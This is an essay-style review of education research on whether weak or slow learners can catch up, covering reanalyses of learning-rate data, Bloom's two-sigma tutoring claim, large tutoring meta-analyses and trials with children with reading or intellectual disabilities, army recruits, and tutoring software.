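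Learners clearly differ in speed when they go through both lessons and exercises. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, people learned Python online at their own pace, and the fastest moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The faster learners also wrote more accurate programs afterwards. But the two and a half times figure compares the extremes of a small group. If speeds followed a bell curve, a person at the 75th percentile was about 1.3 times as fast as one at the 25th.

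Skycak does not think anyone's level is fixed, and he expects that most people can learn algebra and some basic calculus with enough practice. He thinks the practice a slower learner needs multiplies as the subject becomes more abstract and there is more to remember. At some point the skill is no longer worth the hours to the student, and eventually the hours needed would exceed a lifetime.

### Refitting the same records

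Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets. They closely reproduced the published results, then changed which attempts they included. The number of attempts a student made at a skill ranged from a handful to several hundred, and the few long sequences dominated the estimates. In one college dataset, 16 per cent of the sequences supplied 80 per cent of the answers.

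People improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through someone's first ten attempts is steeper than a line through their first 300. If two students practised for very different lengths of time, the difference between their slopes reflects both how fast they learn and how long they kept going.

In the first refit, Lee and colleagues kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent across the 20 datasets where they could do this, while the spread of starting points hardly changed. In the second refit, they fitted sequences of up to ten attempts separately from longer ones in nine datasets. In all nine, the spread of learning rates was larger in the short sequences, typically by a factor of more than three.

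The table below repeats the earlier example with double the spread. The average rate is still 0.09, and the calculation assumes that rates follow a bell curve.

| Student | Attempts to reach 80%, published spread | Attempts to reach 80%, doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 74%, average rate | 4 | 4 |
| Starts at 55%, rate at the 75th percentile | 12 | 11 |
| Starts at 55%, average rate | 13 | 13 |
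| Starts at 55%, rate at the 25th percentile | 15 | 16 |
| Starts at 55%, rate at the 10th percentile | 16 | 21 |

For most students, the starting point still matters far more than the learning rate, so doubling the spread in rates does not overturn the main result of 2023. The change matters much more for the slowest tenth, who need more time to learn every new skill. If a student at the 10th percentile for rate starts each skill at the same level as the average student and practices the same amount for ten years, the slower student covers what the average student learns in about eight years under the published spread, or about six under the doubled one. The average rate also rose in the refits, but too little to change these figures much.

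A several-fold difference in the spread of learning rates matters more. In a high-school geometry dataset, a student at the 10th percentile learns at about a third of the average rate when estimated from short sequences, and at nearly four-fifths when estimated from long ones. Lee and colleagues think the question is still open, and do not claim that either figure is correct or that students learn at very different rates. They also point out that students might both start at different points and learn at somewhat different rates, with both differences building up over the years.

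### Wheel-spinning and the missing learners

Some students practise a skill repeatedly without improving, which Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named *wheel-spinning*. They suggested that these students' long practice sequences pull down the estimated average learning rate. Many tutoring systems stop giving students practice on a skill once they seem to have mastered it, so the students with long sequences are often the ones who are stuck.

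The refits contain signs of this. In four of the nine datasets that Lee and colleagues split by sequence length, the average learning rate was close to zero in sequences of more than ten attempts. Three of the four came from software that taught fractions in upper elementary school. Wheel-spinning is one explanation, but some students may have kept practising a skill they already had. A flat average can also hide progress, because quick learners leave and struggling ones stay. When researchers split flat curves from one tutoring system by type of student, they found learning in about 70 per cent of the skills.

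For a student who is spinning, Carroll's "time needed" is infinite under that teaching. The student may lack an earlier skill that the exercises require, in which case a hundred more of the same exercises will not help, but a different lesson might. The model's formula cannot represent this because it multiplies a steady rate by a number of attempts.

The students whom schools are most likely to write off are also scarce in these records. The 2023 study did not examine children with disabilities, as The Hechinger Report notes. Eleven of the 26 datasets came from college students or other adults, who had already finished school or returned to study. More than half of the learners came from a single algebra dataset in which the typical student answered seven questions. With so few answers, the model pulls its estimate for each student towards the average, so a student who gave up early can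 look like an ordinary learner. The headline comparison of the 25th and 75th percentiles also leaves out the bottom quarter. The MATHia replication is better on this point because it used a broad sample of American pupils and found little spread even outside the middle half.

Weaker students also don't necessarily do the extra practice they would need to catch up if everyone learned at the same rate. In the first of the chemistry study's two semesters, students at the 25th percentile of mathematical preparation made about 1,300 practice attempts and those at the 75th made about 1,570, although all of them had the same material available. The gap was similar in the second semester. Koedinger himself told The Hechinger Report that students probably learn at different rates with pencil and paper, where nobody corrects them immediately. According to the article, many students also soon lose motivation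 on a screen and need more contact with people.

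## Trials of human tutoring: how large the gains are and how long they last

Students who lose motivation on a screen might keep working with a person beside them. A human tutor can also correct mistakes as they happen and go back to material the student missed years earlier. Trials of human tutoring are therefore a good test of how far weak students get with much more individual teaching than schools normally give.

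Much of the hope for enormous gains comes from Benjamin Bloom's 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", which made the claim of a 2 SD effect. (Sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation.) Bloom inferred that most students could learn far more than they do, and he challenged researchers to find a method that schools could afford and that worked nearly as well as tutoring. Developers of tutoring software took up the challenge. Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, promoted its AI tutor in a 2023 talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

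### Where two standard deviations came from

Bloom took the figure from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, read both and describes them in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. Anania and Burke randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to ordinary whole-class lessons, to mastery learning in a class, or to tutoring. The fourth and fifth graders learned probability, and the eighth graders learned map-making. After three weeks, the tutored students scored about 2 SD higher than the students in ordinary classes.

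Von Hippel expected to find poor work but liked the experiments. He thinks the gains were real, but the tutored students got a lot besides a tutor. All students took a quiz at the end of each unit. A tutored student who scored below 80 per cent in Anania's experiment, or 90 per cent in Burke's, got feedback on the concepts they had missed and took a new quiz, then repeated this if they still scored too low. Students in the ordinary classes never took a second quiz. Bloom wrote that tutored students needed very little of this corrective work, but in Anania's experiment they scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three.

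The retests also took time, about an hour a week by Burke's account. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, a critique from an assessment company, draws on one of the dissertations and says the course was eleven 40-minute lessons, or about two and a half hours a week. If both experiments kept to that timetable, the tutored students had around 40 per cent more teaching than the others. Not all of them were taught one-to-one, because two of the grades had too few of the undergraduate tutors, so each tutor there took three students.

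The mastery-learning classes had feedback and retests but no tutors, and they scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes. That leaves about 0.9 SD for tutoring itself, though this may be an overestimate. Kurt VanLehn, who reviewed tutoring research in 2011, pointed out that the tutored students also had to meet a higher standard. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a blog review that reports his point, cites a 1990 meta-analysis in which raising the pass mark from 70 to 80 per cent did little for students' results, but raising it to 90 or 100 per cent did a lot.

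The test also made a large effect more likely. It covered only the three weeks' material, which was new to the students, and the researchers had written it themselves. Students took it as soon as the course ended. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, in which the average effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests of this kind and 0.27 SD on standardized ones. If the remaining 0.9 SD tutoring effect in Bloom's experiments shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.29 SD on a standardized test, close to what modern trials find.

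We can learn little about students judged unteachable from Anania's and Burke's results, because everyone began the course knowing almost nothing about the topic, so a child who was years behind in school mathematics had less to catch up on than usual. Research on mastery learning, which Bloom combined with tutoring, is more useful. The 1990 meta-analysis found an effect of 0.61 SD for weaker students and 0.40 SD for stronger ones, although the difference could be due to chance. In a large Chilean study, low performers gained 0.58 SD and high performers nothing, but the classes that used mastery learning were better off to begin with. An Israeli study found a gain of 1.78 SD, close to Bloom's figure, among children whose parents had not gone to high school. Its author assigned students at random but not teachers, so a few very good teachers could explain the result.

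Robert Slavin, who had objected that mastery learning takes time from other lessons, reviewed the better studies in 1987. He found moderate gains on tests tied closely to the lessons and essentially none on standardized tests. In the 1990 meta-analysis, the average gain on standardized tests was also small, at 0.08 SD. Even so, weak students can evidently learn a defined unit very well if someone insists that they do.

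### How the average shrinks as programmes grow

Researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials of tutoring since Bloom's time. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled dozens of them and found consistently substantial gains. An earlier version put the average gain at 0.37 SD over 96 trials, none of which came near 2 SD. *Tutoring* (Loeb and Robinson) gives a lower average of about 0.29 SD for an analysis of 96 trials. Gains of 0.29 to 0.37 SD would take a student from the 10th percentile to between the 16th and 18th. Tutoring worked best in the early grades, during school hours, and when the tutor was a teacher or paid assistant.

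*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 trials, the largest collection so far, and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Results varied so much between programmes that a new one could plausibly do harm or raise scores by more than 1 SD. Most of the trials were small, and about half tested reading tutoring for young children. The average effect fell steadily as the number of students grew. The last column of the table shows what each effect would mean for a student at the 10th percentile, assuming the SD is that of a whole year group.

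| Students offered tutoring | Average effect | New percentile of a student who starts at the 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD | 23rd |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD | 17th |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD | 15th |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD | 13th |

When Kraft and colleagues kept only American programmes and standardized tests, which matter most to a school district, they found gains of 0.21 SD for programmes of 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for larger ones. Only nine trials in the whole collection had 1,000 students or more, so the figure for the largest programmes is very uncertain.

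They looked for several reasons for the decline. Part of it may not be real. Peer-reviewed articles reported about twice the effect of other studies (0.45 SD against 0.22), which suggests that small studies with disappointing results may go unpublished, although two other checks found little sign of this. Small programmes may also pick students within a narrow band of scores, which inflates the effect size.

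Effects also shrank in larger programmes partly because the tutoring itself differed. Larger programmes were less likely to tutor students one-to-one, and the largest planned about 27 hours of tutoring per student, against 39 hours in programmes of 100 to 399 students. Differences in design, grade and type of test accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the decline in effects. Schools also often delivered less tutoring than they had planned. Effects did not shrink with size, at least up to 999 students, among recent American programmes that met in person during school hours, at least three times a week, in groups of three or fewer and with a set curriculum.

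Their remaining explanation is the most encouraging for weak students. Small programmes served more children who were learning English, had disabilities or came from poor families, and these children may gain more from a tutor than the students a programme adds as it expands. Some earlier studies found larger gains among students who started lower. The comparison between small and large programmes is weaker evidence because the programmes also differ in many other ways.

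Most of the trials (89 per cent) targeted low-performing students, so the averages describe students who were behind. But "low-performing" in this literature usually covers a broad group, many of whom are well above the bottom of their year.

Governments spent heavily on tutoring after the Covid-19 school closures, but the gains were small. Across eight American districts in 2022–23, tutoring and small-group teaching for over 12,000 students raised scores by 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither clearly different from zero. Nashville staffed its programme and got students to attend, and reading scores rose by 0.09 SD, but mathematics scores did not rise. England's national programme raised primary pupils' mathematics scores by 0.06 SD but produced no gains for pupils in their last two years before GCSEs. None of these studies was a randomized trial, so their estimates are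 less reliable than those from the experiments, but all of them found small gains or none.

### Daily tutoring for struggling teenagers in Chicago

Some economists and psychologists doubt that teenagers can catch up at all, arguing that the brain becomes less adaptable with age and that missing skills early makes later teaching less productive. Their doubt is reasonable, since programmes for teenagers have often done worse than those for young children. In *Not Too Late*, Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) used two randomized trials to test this with 5,343 ninth and tenth graders at public high schools in Chicago. Most of the students were Black or Hispanic, and nearly 90 per cent came from low-income families.

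Saga Education, a non-profit, ran the tutoring. Each tutor worked with two students for 50 minutes every school day, in a timetabled class on top of their normal mathematics lesson. About half the session went on topics from earlier grades that the student had never mastered, and the rest followed the regular class. The tutors were mostly recent graduates with no teaching qualification, who had about 100 hours of training and earned $17,000 for the year. This kept the cost to between $3,200 and $4,800 per student, at a time when Chicago spent about $17,000 per pupil each year.

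In the trial that began in 2013, which enrolled only boys, participants gained 0.18 SD on the standardized mathematics test. In the 2014 trial, which included girls, they gained 0.40 SD. Across both trials, the effect on participants was 0.28 SD, and the intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone offered tutoring, was 0.12 SD. The second figure is much lower because only about four in ten of the students offered tutoring attended even one session. Few of the others had refused it, and most had enrolled at a different school or could not fit the class into their timetable.

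Participants' mathematics grades also rose by about half a point on a four-point scale, and the share of mathematics courses they failed fell from 18 to about 10 per cent. Students who would otherwise have failed reached a standard set by their school, which is closer to direct evidence that a judgement about them was mistaken than a change in percentile is. Classroom teachers gave the grades, so the gains are less likely to reflect only coaching for the test. However, teachers can reward effort and behaviour as well as knowledge.

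The average participant started at about the 31st percentile nationally, so most of these students were well behind but not at the very bottom. When Guryan and colleagues split them into quarters by earlier achievement, mathematics grades rose in every quarter, but test scores rose only in the top three. They suggest that the test was too hard to register what the bottom quarter had learned. Another possibility is that these students learned little mathematics and teachers gave them higher grades for trying. In the 2013 trial, the researchers also gave their own test, which included fifth-grade questions. The average gain on it was 0.20 SD, about the same as on the official test, but this average does not show whether the bottom quarter improved.

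Even for the students who clearly gained, 0.28 SD is about two-thirds of what someone at the 10th percentile needs to reach the 20th. At that pace, the student would need four to five years of daily tutoring to reach the average, assuming each year's gain lasted and added to the one before. Few students had even a second year, because the tutoring took up an elective and they had other graduation requirements to meet.

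### Cheaper tutoring and fewer hours

Saga later halved the number of tutors by assigning four students to each tutor. Each day, two students worked with the tutor while the other two used ALEKS, a program that adapts mathematics problems and hints to each student, and the next day they swapped. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2024) tested this model in Chicago and New York high schools in *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* In 2018–19 they randomized 2,005 ninth graders, and the intent-to-treat effect on standardized mathematics tests was 0.19 SD. Participants gained 0.23 SD, which was statistically indistinguishable from the gain with a tutor every day, and the model cost about 30 per cent less. Participants also failed 22 per cent fewer mathematics courses.

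The pandemic cancelled the tests for another group, who started in 2019–20, but their mid-year grades rose about as much as grades had the year before. The tutored and comparison students differed slightly at the start of both years. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that these differences were too small to matter and, if anything, made the test result look slightly worse.

The trial cannot show whether the cheaper model works for students whom schools have written off, because its rules kept many of them out. Students had to have passed more than a quarter of the previous year's courses and attended at least 40 per cent of school days. At the request of the schools and Saga, the rules also barred students with autism, emotional disorders, or the official label "educable mentally handicapped". The researchers wanted students who were likely to attend and benefit, which was sensible given the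 limited places. But as a result, the best evidence for combining a tutor with software comes from a group that left out many of the weakest students. Children with severe reading or intellectual disabilities appear only in separate, smaller trials.

Other organisations have since adapted both Saga models. The Personalized Learning Initiative, which the University of Chicago and the research organisation MDRC run, randomized 17,330 students in eight American school systems in 2023–24. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants gained 0.055 SD from standard tutoring, which cost about $2,000 per student, and 0.085 SD from cheaper versions at about $1,200, most of which used larger groups and software. Both gains are real, but only a fifth to a third of what Saga's students gained.

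The researchers attribute the smaller gains to fewer hours of tutoring. Participants in the original Saga trials received between 34 and 82 hours a year, while the averages in the new programmes ranged from about 11 to 38. Students seemed to learn about as much per minute in both. Staff told the researchers that the school day had too many competing demands to fit in more tutoring, a problem Slavin had raised about mastery learning. Voluntary after-school sessions didn't solve this, because only a small share of the students who needed help came.

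If they are right, weak students need more of the same teaching, and a cheap source of extra hours would be very valuable. Their evidence is only suggestive. They did not assign tutoring hours at random, so schools that delivered more tutoring may also have been better organised in other ways. The comparison of hours also exaggerates the shortfall, because the new averages include students who never attended a session and the Saga figures do not.

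### One year later

When a tutor leaves in June, students learn the next year's mathematics without that tutor. Follow-up results vary a good deal between programmes.

| Programme | Measure | Gain at the end | Gain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial classes in India | Test scores | 0.28 SD | 0.10 SD after a year |
| Mastery learning in mathematics, grades 1 to 6 | Researchers' own test | 0.64 SD | 0.49 SD after three months |
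| Daily tutoring in Chicago, participants | Standardized mathematics test | 0.28 SD | 0.23 SD in eleventh grade |
| Daily tutoring in Chicago, participants | Mathematics grades (four-point scale) | 0.52 points | 0.25 points in eleventh grade |
| Tutor and software on alternate days, participants | Mid-year mathematics grades (four-point scale) | About 0.2 points | 0.15 points a year later |

The Indian programme, by the charity Pratham, hired local women at a tenth of a teacher's pay to teach basic skills to groups of 15 to 20 children. The children furthest behind gained most at first, but almost two-thirds of the average gain had disappeared within a year. Slavin found that gains from mastery learning also faded. In most of the studies he reviewed that retested students weeks or months later, the difference from ordinary classes was no longer significant.

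The Chicago test result is much better. Participants were still 0.23 SD ahead in eleventh grade, one or two years after most of them had finished tutoring. This is the best evidence in these trials that struggling teenagers can keep their gains, but only 56 per cent of the original students have an eleventh-grade score, as some had left the city's schools or missed the test. The tutoring also had no detectable effect on graduation. The estimate was a rise of 1.3 percentage points in on-time graduation, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of nearly 8.

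The half-year version of the alternating programme, which the pandemic cut short, left no significant gain the following year. That may be because the students had fewer hours, or because that year was so disrupted.

Several things could make a gain fade. Students may forget skills they stop practising, which is the likely cause according to Nintil. They may return to lessons too advanced for them to use what the tutor taught. The comparison group may catch up when its class reaches the same material. Or scores may spread out as students get older, so the same lead in points becomes a smaller effect size.

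These explanations have different consequences for the student. Suppose tutored children learn to add fractions in fifth grade and score 60 on a test where the comparison group scores 50, and a year later both groups score 65. The tutored children have forgotten nothing, but the effect has vanished because the comparison children reached the same level without a tutor. Tutoring brought the skill forward by a year. If the tutored children had instead dropped back to 50 while the comparison group stayed there, the effect would have vanished because of forgetting. An effect size measures only the difference between the groups, so a researcher who wants to tell these cases apart has to report both groups' scores on a scale that stays the same from year to year.

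Neither case is evidence of a higher skill ceiling. If the other students catch up, the level was within reach of ordinary teaching. If the tutored students forget, they did reach the level once, which may be enough to prove a teacher's judgement wrong, but they cannot build on a skill they no longer have. Faded gains are not evidence of a fixed ceiling either. A student who gets one year of tutoring and then returns to lessons that had not worked for them has not had both good teaching and enough time, and nobody in these trials got more than two years of tutoring.

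## Trials with the learners least expected to succeed

In Chicago, daily tutoring raised test scores for every quarter of students except the lowest, and the eligibility rules of the later trial, which combined tutors with software, excluded many of the weakest students. Other researchers have recruited these learners, including children who could barely read after years in special classes, children with IQs as low as 40, and army recruits near the bottom of the aptitude test. People did almost all the teaching in these trials, but the results are still the most direct evidence on whether the label "unteachable" is accurate.

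### From the bottom 2 per cent to the average range

Torgesen, Alexander and colleagues (2001), in *Intensive Remedial Instruction for Children with Severe Reading Disabilities*, taught 60 children aged eight to ten from special classes in three Florida elementary schools. The children were in the bottom 2 per cent of their age group for reading, but their average IQ was 96, close to the population average. Each child had two 50-minute one-to-one lessons a day with an experienced teacher for eight or nine weeks, for a total of 67.5 hours. The teacher then spent one session a week for eight weeks helping the child use the new skills in class.

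The researchers randomly assigned the children to two phonics programmes. Children in one spent 85 per cent of their time on the sounds in single words, while those in the other spent half of theirs reading and writing ordinary text. Two years later the groups did equally well on every important reading measure.

The trial had no untaught group. The researchers instead compared each child's progress with the same child's progress over the previous 16 months, when the child was in special classes with eight to 18 pupils per teacher. They reported effects of 4.4 and 3.9, but these are not comparable with Bloom's 2 SD or other effect sizes in tutoring research, because the researchers divided by the spread in the children's earlier rates of progress, not by the spread of test scores. The children's scores on standardized tests are easier to interpret. These tests have an average of 100 for each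 age and an SD of 15, and a quarter of all children score below 90. The table combines both groups and covers the 50 children who had not moved away.

| Skill | Score before | Score two years after | Children still below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding out made-up words | 69 | 91 | 38% |
| Reading a passage accurately | 76 | 91 | 35% |
| Reading single real words | 68 | 86 | 64% |
| Understanding short passages | 83 | 96 | 18% |
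| Reading a passage quickly | 71 | 72 | 89% |

The gain in sounding out words took the average child from the 2nd percentile to about the 27th. Because the researchers picked children with low scores, some recovery was likely anyway, but if the tests were 90 per cent reliable, this would explain only about three of the 22 points gained. The tests compare children with others of their age, so the children rose in rank as well as level. deBoer's claim that nothing reliably raises students at the bottom is therefore too strong for reading accuracy, although teaching 50 children one-to-one with specialists is far from a programme that schools could use everywhere.

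Within a year, the schools had also returned 40 per cent of the children to ordinary classes full-time, compared with about 5 per cent of similar children in the district.

### Why they still read slowly

On passages as hard as the most difficult one they had attempted at the start, the children went from 38 words a minute to 101, and from ten errors to two. Their rank for reading speed hardly changed, because other children of the same age were also speeding up and the gap remained.

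Torgesen and colleagues think the main cause was missed practice. Fluent readers recognise most words at a glance, which a child learns to do by reading each word correctly several times. These children had read very little for years. To catch up, they would have to read more than their classmates for a long time, although reading was harder for them. When the same team helped younger children at risk of reading failure, between kindergarten and second grade, the children's speed did not fall far behind their accuracy. *Effects of intensive reading remediation for second and third graders* also reports gains in speed. In that trial, children who had eight months of explicit teaching improved more than those in their schools' own remedial programmes, and largely kept their gains a year later.

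Torgesen and colleagues also found some support for a less hopeful explanation, that some of the children may have a limit on processing speed that practice does not remove. The children remained somewhat slow at naming letters and digits, and those who named them slowly tended to read slowly. If missed practice is the main cause of their slow reading, they would need many more hours of reading than the trial provided.

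### Reading with an IQ below 80

Jill Allor, Patricia Mathes and colleagues at Southern Methodist University in Dallas tested the common belief that students with intellectual disabilities have little or no ability to read independently, which Samuels (2014) noted in *Sparking Literacy Gains for Students With Intellectual Disabilities*. Their study included 141 children with IQs between 40 and 80, most of them about seven at the start. According to *Is Scientifically Based Reading Instruction Effective for Students With Below-Average IQs?* (2014), 76 of them had phonics-based lessons in groups of one to four for 40 to 50 minutes a day, over one to four school years. The other 65 had their schools' usual teaching.

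The average child in the programme had 95 weeks of lessons, according to Blueprints' *SRA Early Interventions in Reading*, a review by a registry that rates programmes for young people. With full attendance, that is about 350 hours, five times what Torgesen's pupils received. The taught children made more progress on 11 of 12 measures of language and reading, and ended with a 0.69 SD advantage in reading comprehension. After four years, those with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities could read independently at first-grade level, and some at a higher level, according to SMU's *Low IQ students learn to read at 1st-grade level*.

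Most children reach that level at about seven, and these children were about eleven. SMU's *Project Maximize* reports that many took two to four years to make one year's progress in the curriculum. At about 125 hours a year, that is 250 to 500 hours of small-group teaching for each year's progress in reading. A school that gave such a child one normal year of lessons and then tested them could easily conclude that the child was unable to read.

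Children with higher IQs started ahead and learned faster on average. A presentation by Allor and Champlin, *Maximizing Literacy Outcomes for Students with Intellectual Disabilities*, gives comprehension scores adjusted for IQ. At an IQ of 75, taught children scored 97 and comparison children 86. At an IQ of 47, they scored 47 and 36. The advantage is 11 points at both IQs because the calculation assumes that every child benefits equally, so it cannot show whether the children with the lowest IQs gained less. In these data, the benefit of the teaching was as large as the usual difference between children six IQ points apart. An earlier report on the project's children with moderate disabilities, *Teaching Students with Moderate Intellectual Disabilities to Read*, also found significant benefits on most measures, so the gains did not come only from the most able.

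The trial has several weaknesses. Allor and Mathes had designed the programme they were testing. The researchers replaced the 41 children who left during the trial, but did not check whether the kind of child who left differed between the groups. Only 95 children took the comprehension test, and none had taken it at the start. Some of the comparison group's teaching was also undemanding. About half of the children with IQs below 70 in that group followed a structured reading course, while others did activities such as writing their names and listening to stories.

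### Training time in the US Army

Employers face the same problem with adults who learn slowly. In October 1966, through Project 100,000, the US Defense Department lowered its entry standard to the legal minimum, the 10th percentile on the aptitude test. The Army expected about a quarter of its trainees to score between the 10th and 20th percentiles, and it had little idea how to train them.

Fox, Taylor and Caylor taught military tasks to 183 recruits with high, average or low test scores (*Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges*, 1969). They designed the teaching to give low scorers the best possible chance, regardless of cost. Each man learned one-on-one with an instructor, who used simple language and pictures and corrected every answer at once. On most tasks, the man repeated the exercise until he met a set standard or used up his allotted rounds. This is close to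 the mix of tutoring and mastery learning that Bloom recommended 15 years later.

| Task and standard | High scorers who had met it | Low scorers who had met it | Low scorers who never met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a missile in 34 steps with fewer than five prompts | 95% by round 5 | 10% by round 5 | 24% after 15 rounds |
| Name 26 map symbols without error | 100% by round 3 | 12% by round 3 | 21% after 12 rounds |
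| Plot an aircraft's position, nine out of ten correct | 75% after round 1 | Under 10% after round 1 | 25% after 10 rounds |

Depending on the task, the low scorers needed two to four times as much training time as the high scorers and two to six times as much prompting. Recruits with middle scores were usually closer to the high scorers.

These results also bear on the dispute about practice records. None of the men had handled the rifle or, as far as the researchers could tell, seen the map symbols before, so they began almost level. After the same first lesson in plotting, three-quarters of the high scorers could do the task and hardly any of the low scorers could. This gap would appear in a practice log as a difference in starting point, which is what Skycak objects to. When the men practised assembling and dismantling the rifle against the clock, the gap between high and low scorers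 shrank but did not close.

Low scorers who had learned a task seemed to know it as well as the other men. When the instructors took away the written checklist for the missile task without warning, the low scorers who had met the standard needed about 10 prompts, and the others about 12. The difference could be due to chance, and the comparison leaves out the men who had failed. The researchers attributed the difference to low scorers using the checklist less and memorising the steps instead.

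More time was not always enough. Fox and colleagues describe an earlier Army study of tank crew skills in which trainees had half, all, twice or three times the standard hours. In most skills, high scorers with half the standard time did at least as well as low scorers with triple the standard time. In gunnery, low scorers were still far from adequate even then. The laboratory tasks, by contrast, took no more than an hour and a half each, so a man who could not plot an aircraft after ten rounds might have managed it after thirty.

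The study included nobody below the legal minimum, so it does not support the commentators who cite that minimum as proof that people below it cannot learn useful work. It does show that men just above the minimum cost considerably more to train, which would be a good enough reason for an army to have one.

### Skills beyond those taught

Burgoyne, Duff and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy of a reading and language intervention for children with Down syndrome*, studied 57 children aged five to ten in ordinary English primary schools. Teaching assistants gave half of them a daily 40-minute individual session of phonics, book reading and new vocabulary. The others continued their usual schooling, with one-to-one support from an assistant, for 20 weeks before starting the same programme.

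After the first 20 weeks, the taught children could read 4.6 more words on a test than before, while the waiting group had gained 2.0. The taught children went from knowing 15 of 32 letter sounds to 22, compared with 13 to 16 in the waiting group. *Language interventions for improving oral language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders*, the plan for a review of such trials, gives the effects as 0.23 standard deviations for word reading and 0.47 for saying the taught words. The researchers found no reliable gain in spelling, grammar, general vocabulary or reading made-up words such as "neg". Reading made-up words matters because a child who can do it can also work out real words that nobody has taught.

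After 40 weeks, the first group had attended about 137 of 200 sessions, or some 92 hours, but could read on average only 1.5 of six made-up words. Their lead over the waiting group, which by then had received 20 weeks of lessons, was almost as large as before (0.22 SD in word reading) but no longer statistically significant. These children learned what their assistants taught them, but the tests detected little learning beyond that.

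Torgesen's pupils, by contrast, could use their new skill on words they had never seen. Their scores for understanding and using spoken language also rose from 79 to 90 over the trial and follow-up, although nobody had set out to teach that. The researchers credit the constant discussion between teacher and child. But spelling scores stayed at about 75, and arithmetic, which the lessons did not cover, did not improve.

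If the least able learners gain mainly the particular skills they practise, a tutor has to teach each skill they will need, which takes many hours. Such narrow gains would also make Gottfredson's argument about jobs that keep changing harder to dismiss for these learners.

### Learners who did not respond

Every trial left some learners short of the standard, and how many depends heavily on where the researchers set it. About a quarter of children in general score below 90 on reading tests like those used in the Florida trial. After the teaching, more than a third of the children in that trial still scored below 90 for sounding out made-up words and for reading a passage accurately, and almost two-thirds did for reading single real words. Torgesen and colleagues estimate that giving this teaching to every child with a reading disability would reduce the share of all children who leave elementary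 school with severe difficulty in reading accurately from about 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. In the Army study, between a fifth and a quarter of low scorers failed each of the three harder tasks in the table above. After 40 weeks in the Down syndrome trial, at least one child in each group could not read a single word on the test.

Most of the Florida children improved at similar rates during the eight weeks of lessons, but their progress diverged over the next two years, and some fell back. Scores in reading single words rose from 86 to 94 among those who returned to ordinary classes and from 78 to 80 among those who stayed in special education. The children who did better after the lessons had better spoken language and, according to their teachers, fewer problems with attention. Those who returned to ordinary classes also tended to be older and to come from better-off homes. The district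 had no dedicated reading lessons for children of that age, so a child who could not yet read for pleasure had few ways to practice.

In the Down syndrome trial, the children who progressed most were younger, understood more speech at the start and attended more sessions. The extra sessions may have helped, or healthier and calmer children may have attended more.

Test scores and diagnoses predicted group averages much better than individual results. Allor reports many cases in which a child with a lower IQ overtook one with a higher IQ, and on almost every Army task a few low scorers did as well as the high scorers. Fox and colleagues point out that a man might score badly because of poor English, unfamiliarity with tests or a bad day. Schools and armies can reasonably use such scores to decide who will probably need extra teaching, but the scores are a poor basis for deciding who should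 not get any.

A learner who has not responded to 67 hours of teaching might respond to 300. Torgesen and colleagues compared their results with those of four other studies of similar children and found that gains in reading single words were fairly steady, at between 0.13 and 0.23 points per hour. At 0.2 points an hour, a child who started with a score of 68 would reach 90 after 110 hours if the gains continued at the same pace. That is a large assumption, and nobody in the trial had that many hours. The researchers warn, about one of the other studies, that without direct evidence we do not know whether continued teaching would be enough.

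### Software with the same learners

Researchers have also started to test whether software can supply some of these hours. *Teaching Early Reading Skills to Adults With Intellectual Disabilities* (Denne, Moody and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of Headsprout, an online programme of early reading lessons that learners worked through with help from family carers or support workers. Headsprout is computer-assisted learning, not a language-model tutor. *The READ-IT study protocol for a feasibility randomised controlled trial* describes a plan to recruit 48 adults and test them after six months.

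The Headsprout study tested whether carers could deliver the programme and whether a larger trial would be practical, so it was too small to show how far such adults can get. *Parent-delivered early language intervention for children with Down syndrome* (Burgoyne, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) was also an early-stage study, with 30 families and no AI. Parents taught children aged three to six, and the main aim was to learn whether families would join and keep going. In both studies a familiar adult supported the learner, so even a good result from Headsprout would not show what the software could do alone.

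## Trials of tutoring software before language models

Headsprout, the reading programme that adults with intellectual disabilities tried with their carers, is an example of computer-assisted learning. Intelligent tutoring systems also follow a student's working and estimate what the student knows. Researchers have compared these systems with ordinary teaching since the 1980s. Hardly any of the trials recruited students whom a school had judged unteachable, but several report separate results for low achievers.

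### How the software follows a student's work

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes an intelligent tutoring system as two loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and picks the next one. The inner loop runs once per step within a problem, checks the step and offers a hint. Computer-assisted learning usually has only the outer loop, so it can mark a final answer wrong but cannot identify the step where the student made the mistake.

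To solve 3x + 5 = 20, one student subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divides by 3 to get x = 5. Another student adds 5 to the right-hand side and writes 3x = 25. A program that checks only answers would not mark an error until this student entered x = 8⅓. A tutoring system can catch the error at the first step and prompt the student to work out what would undo the + 5. It can also record that this student has trouble with inverse operations but has not yet shown trouble with division.

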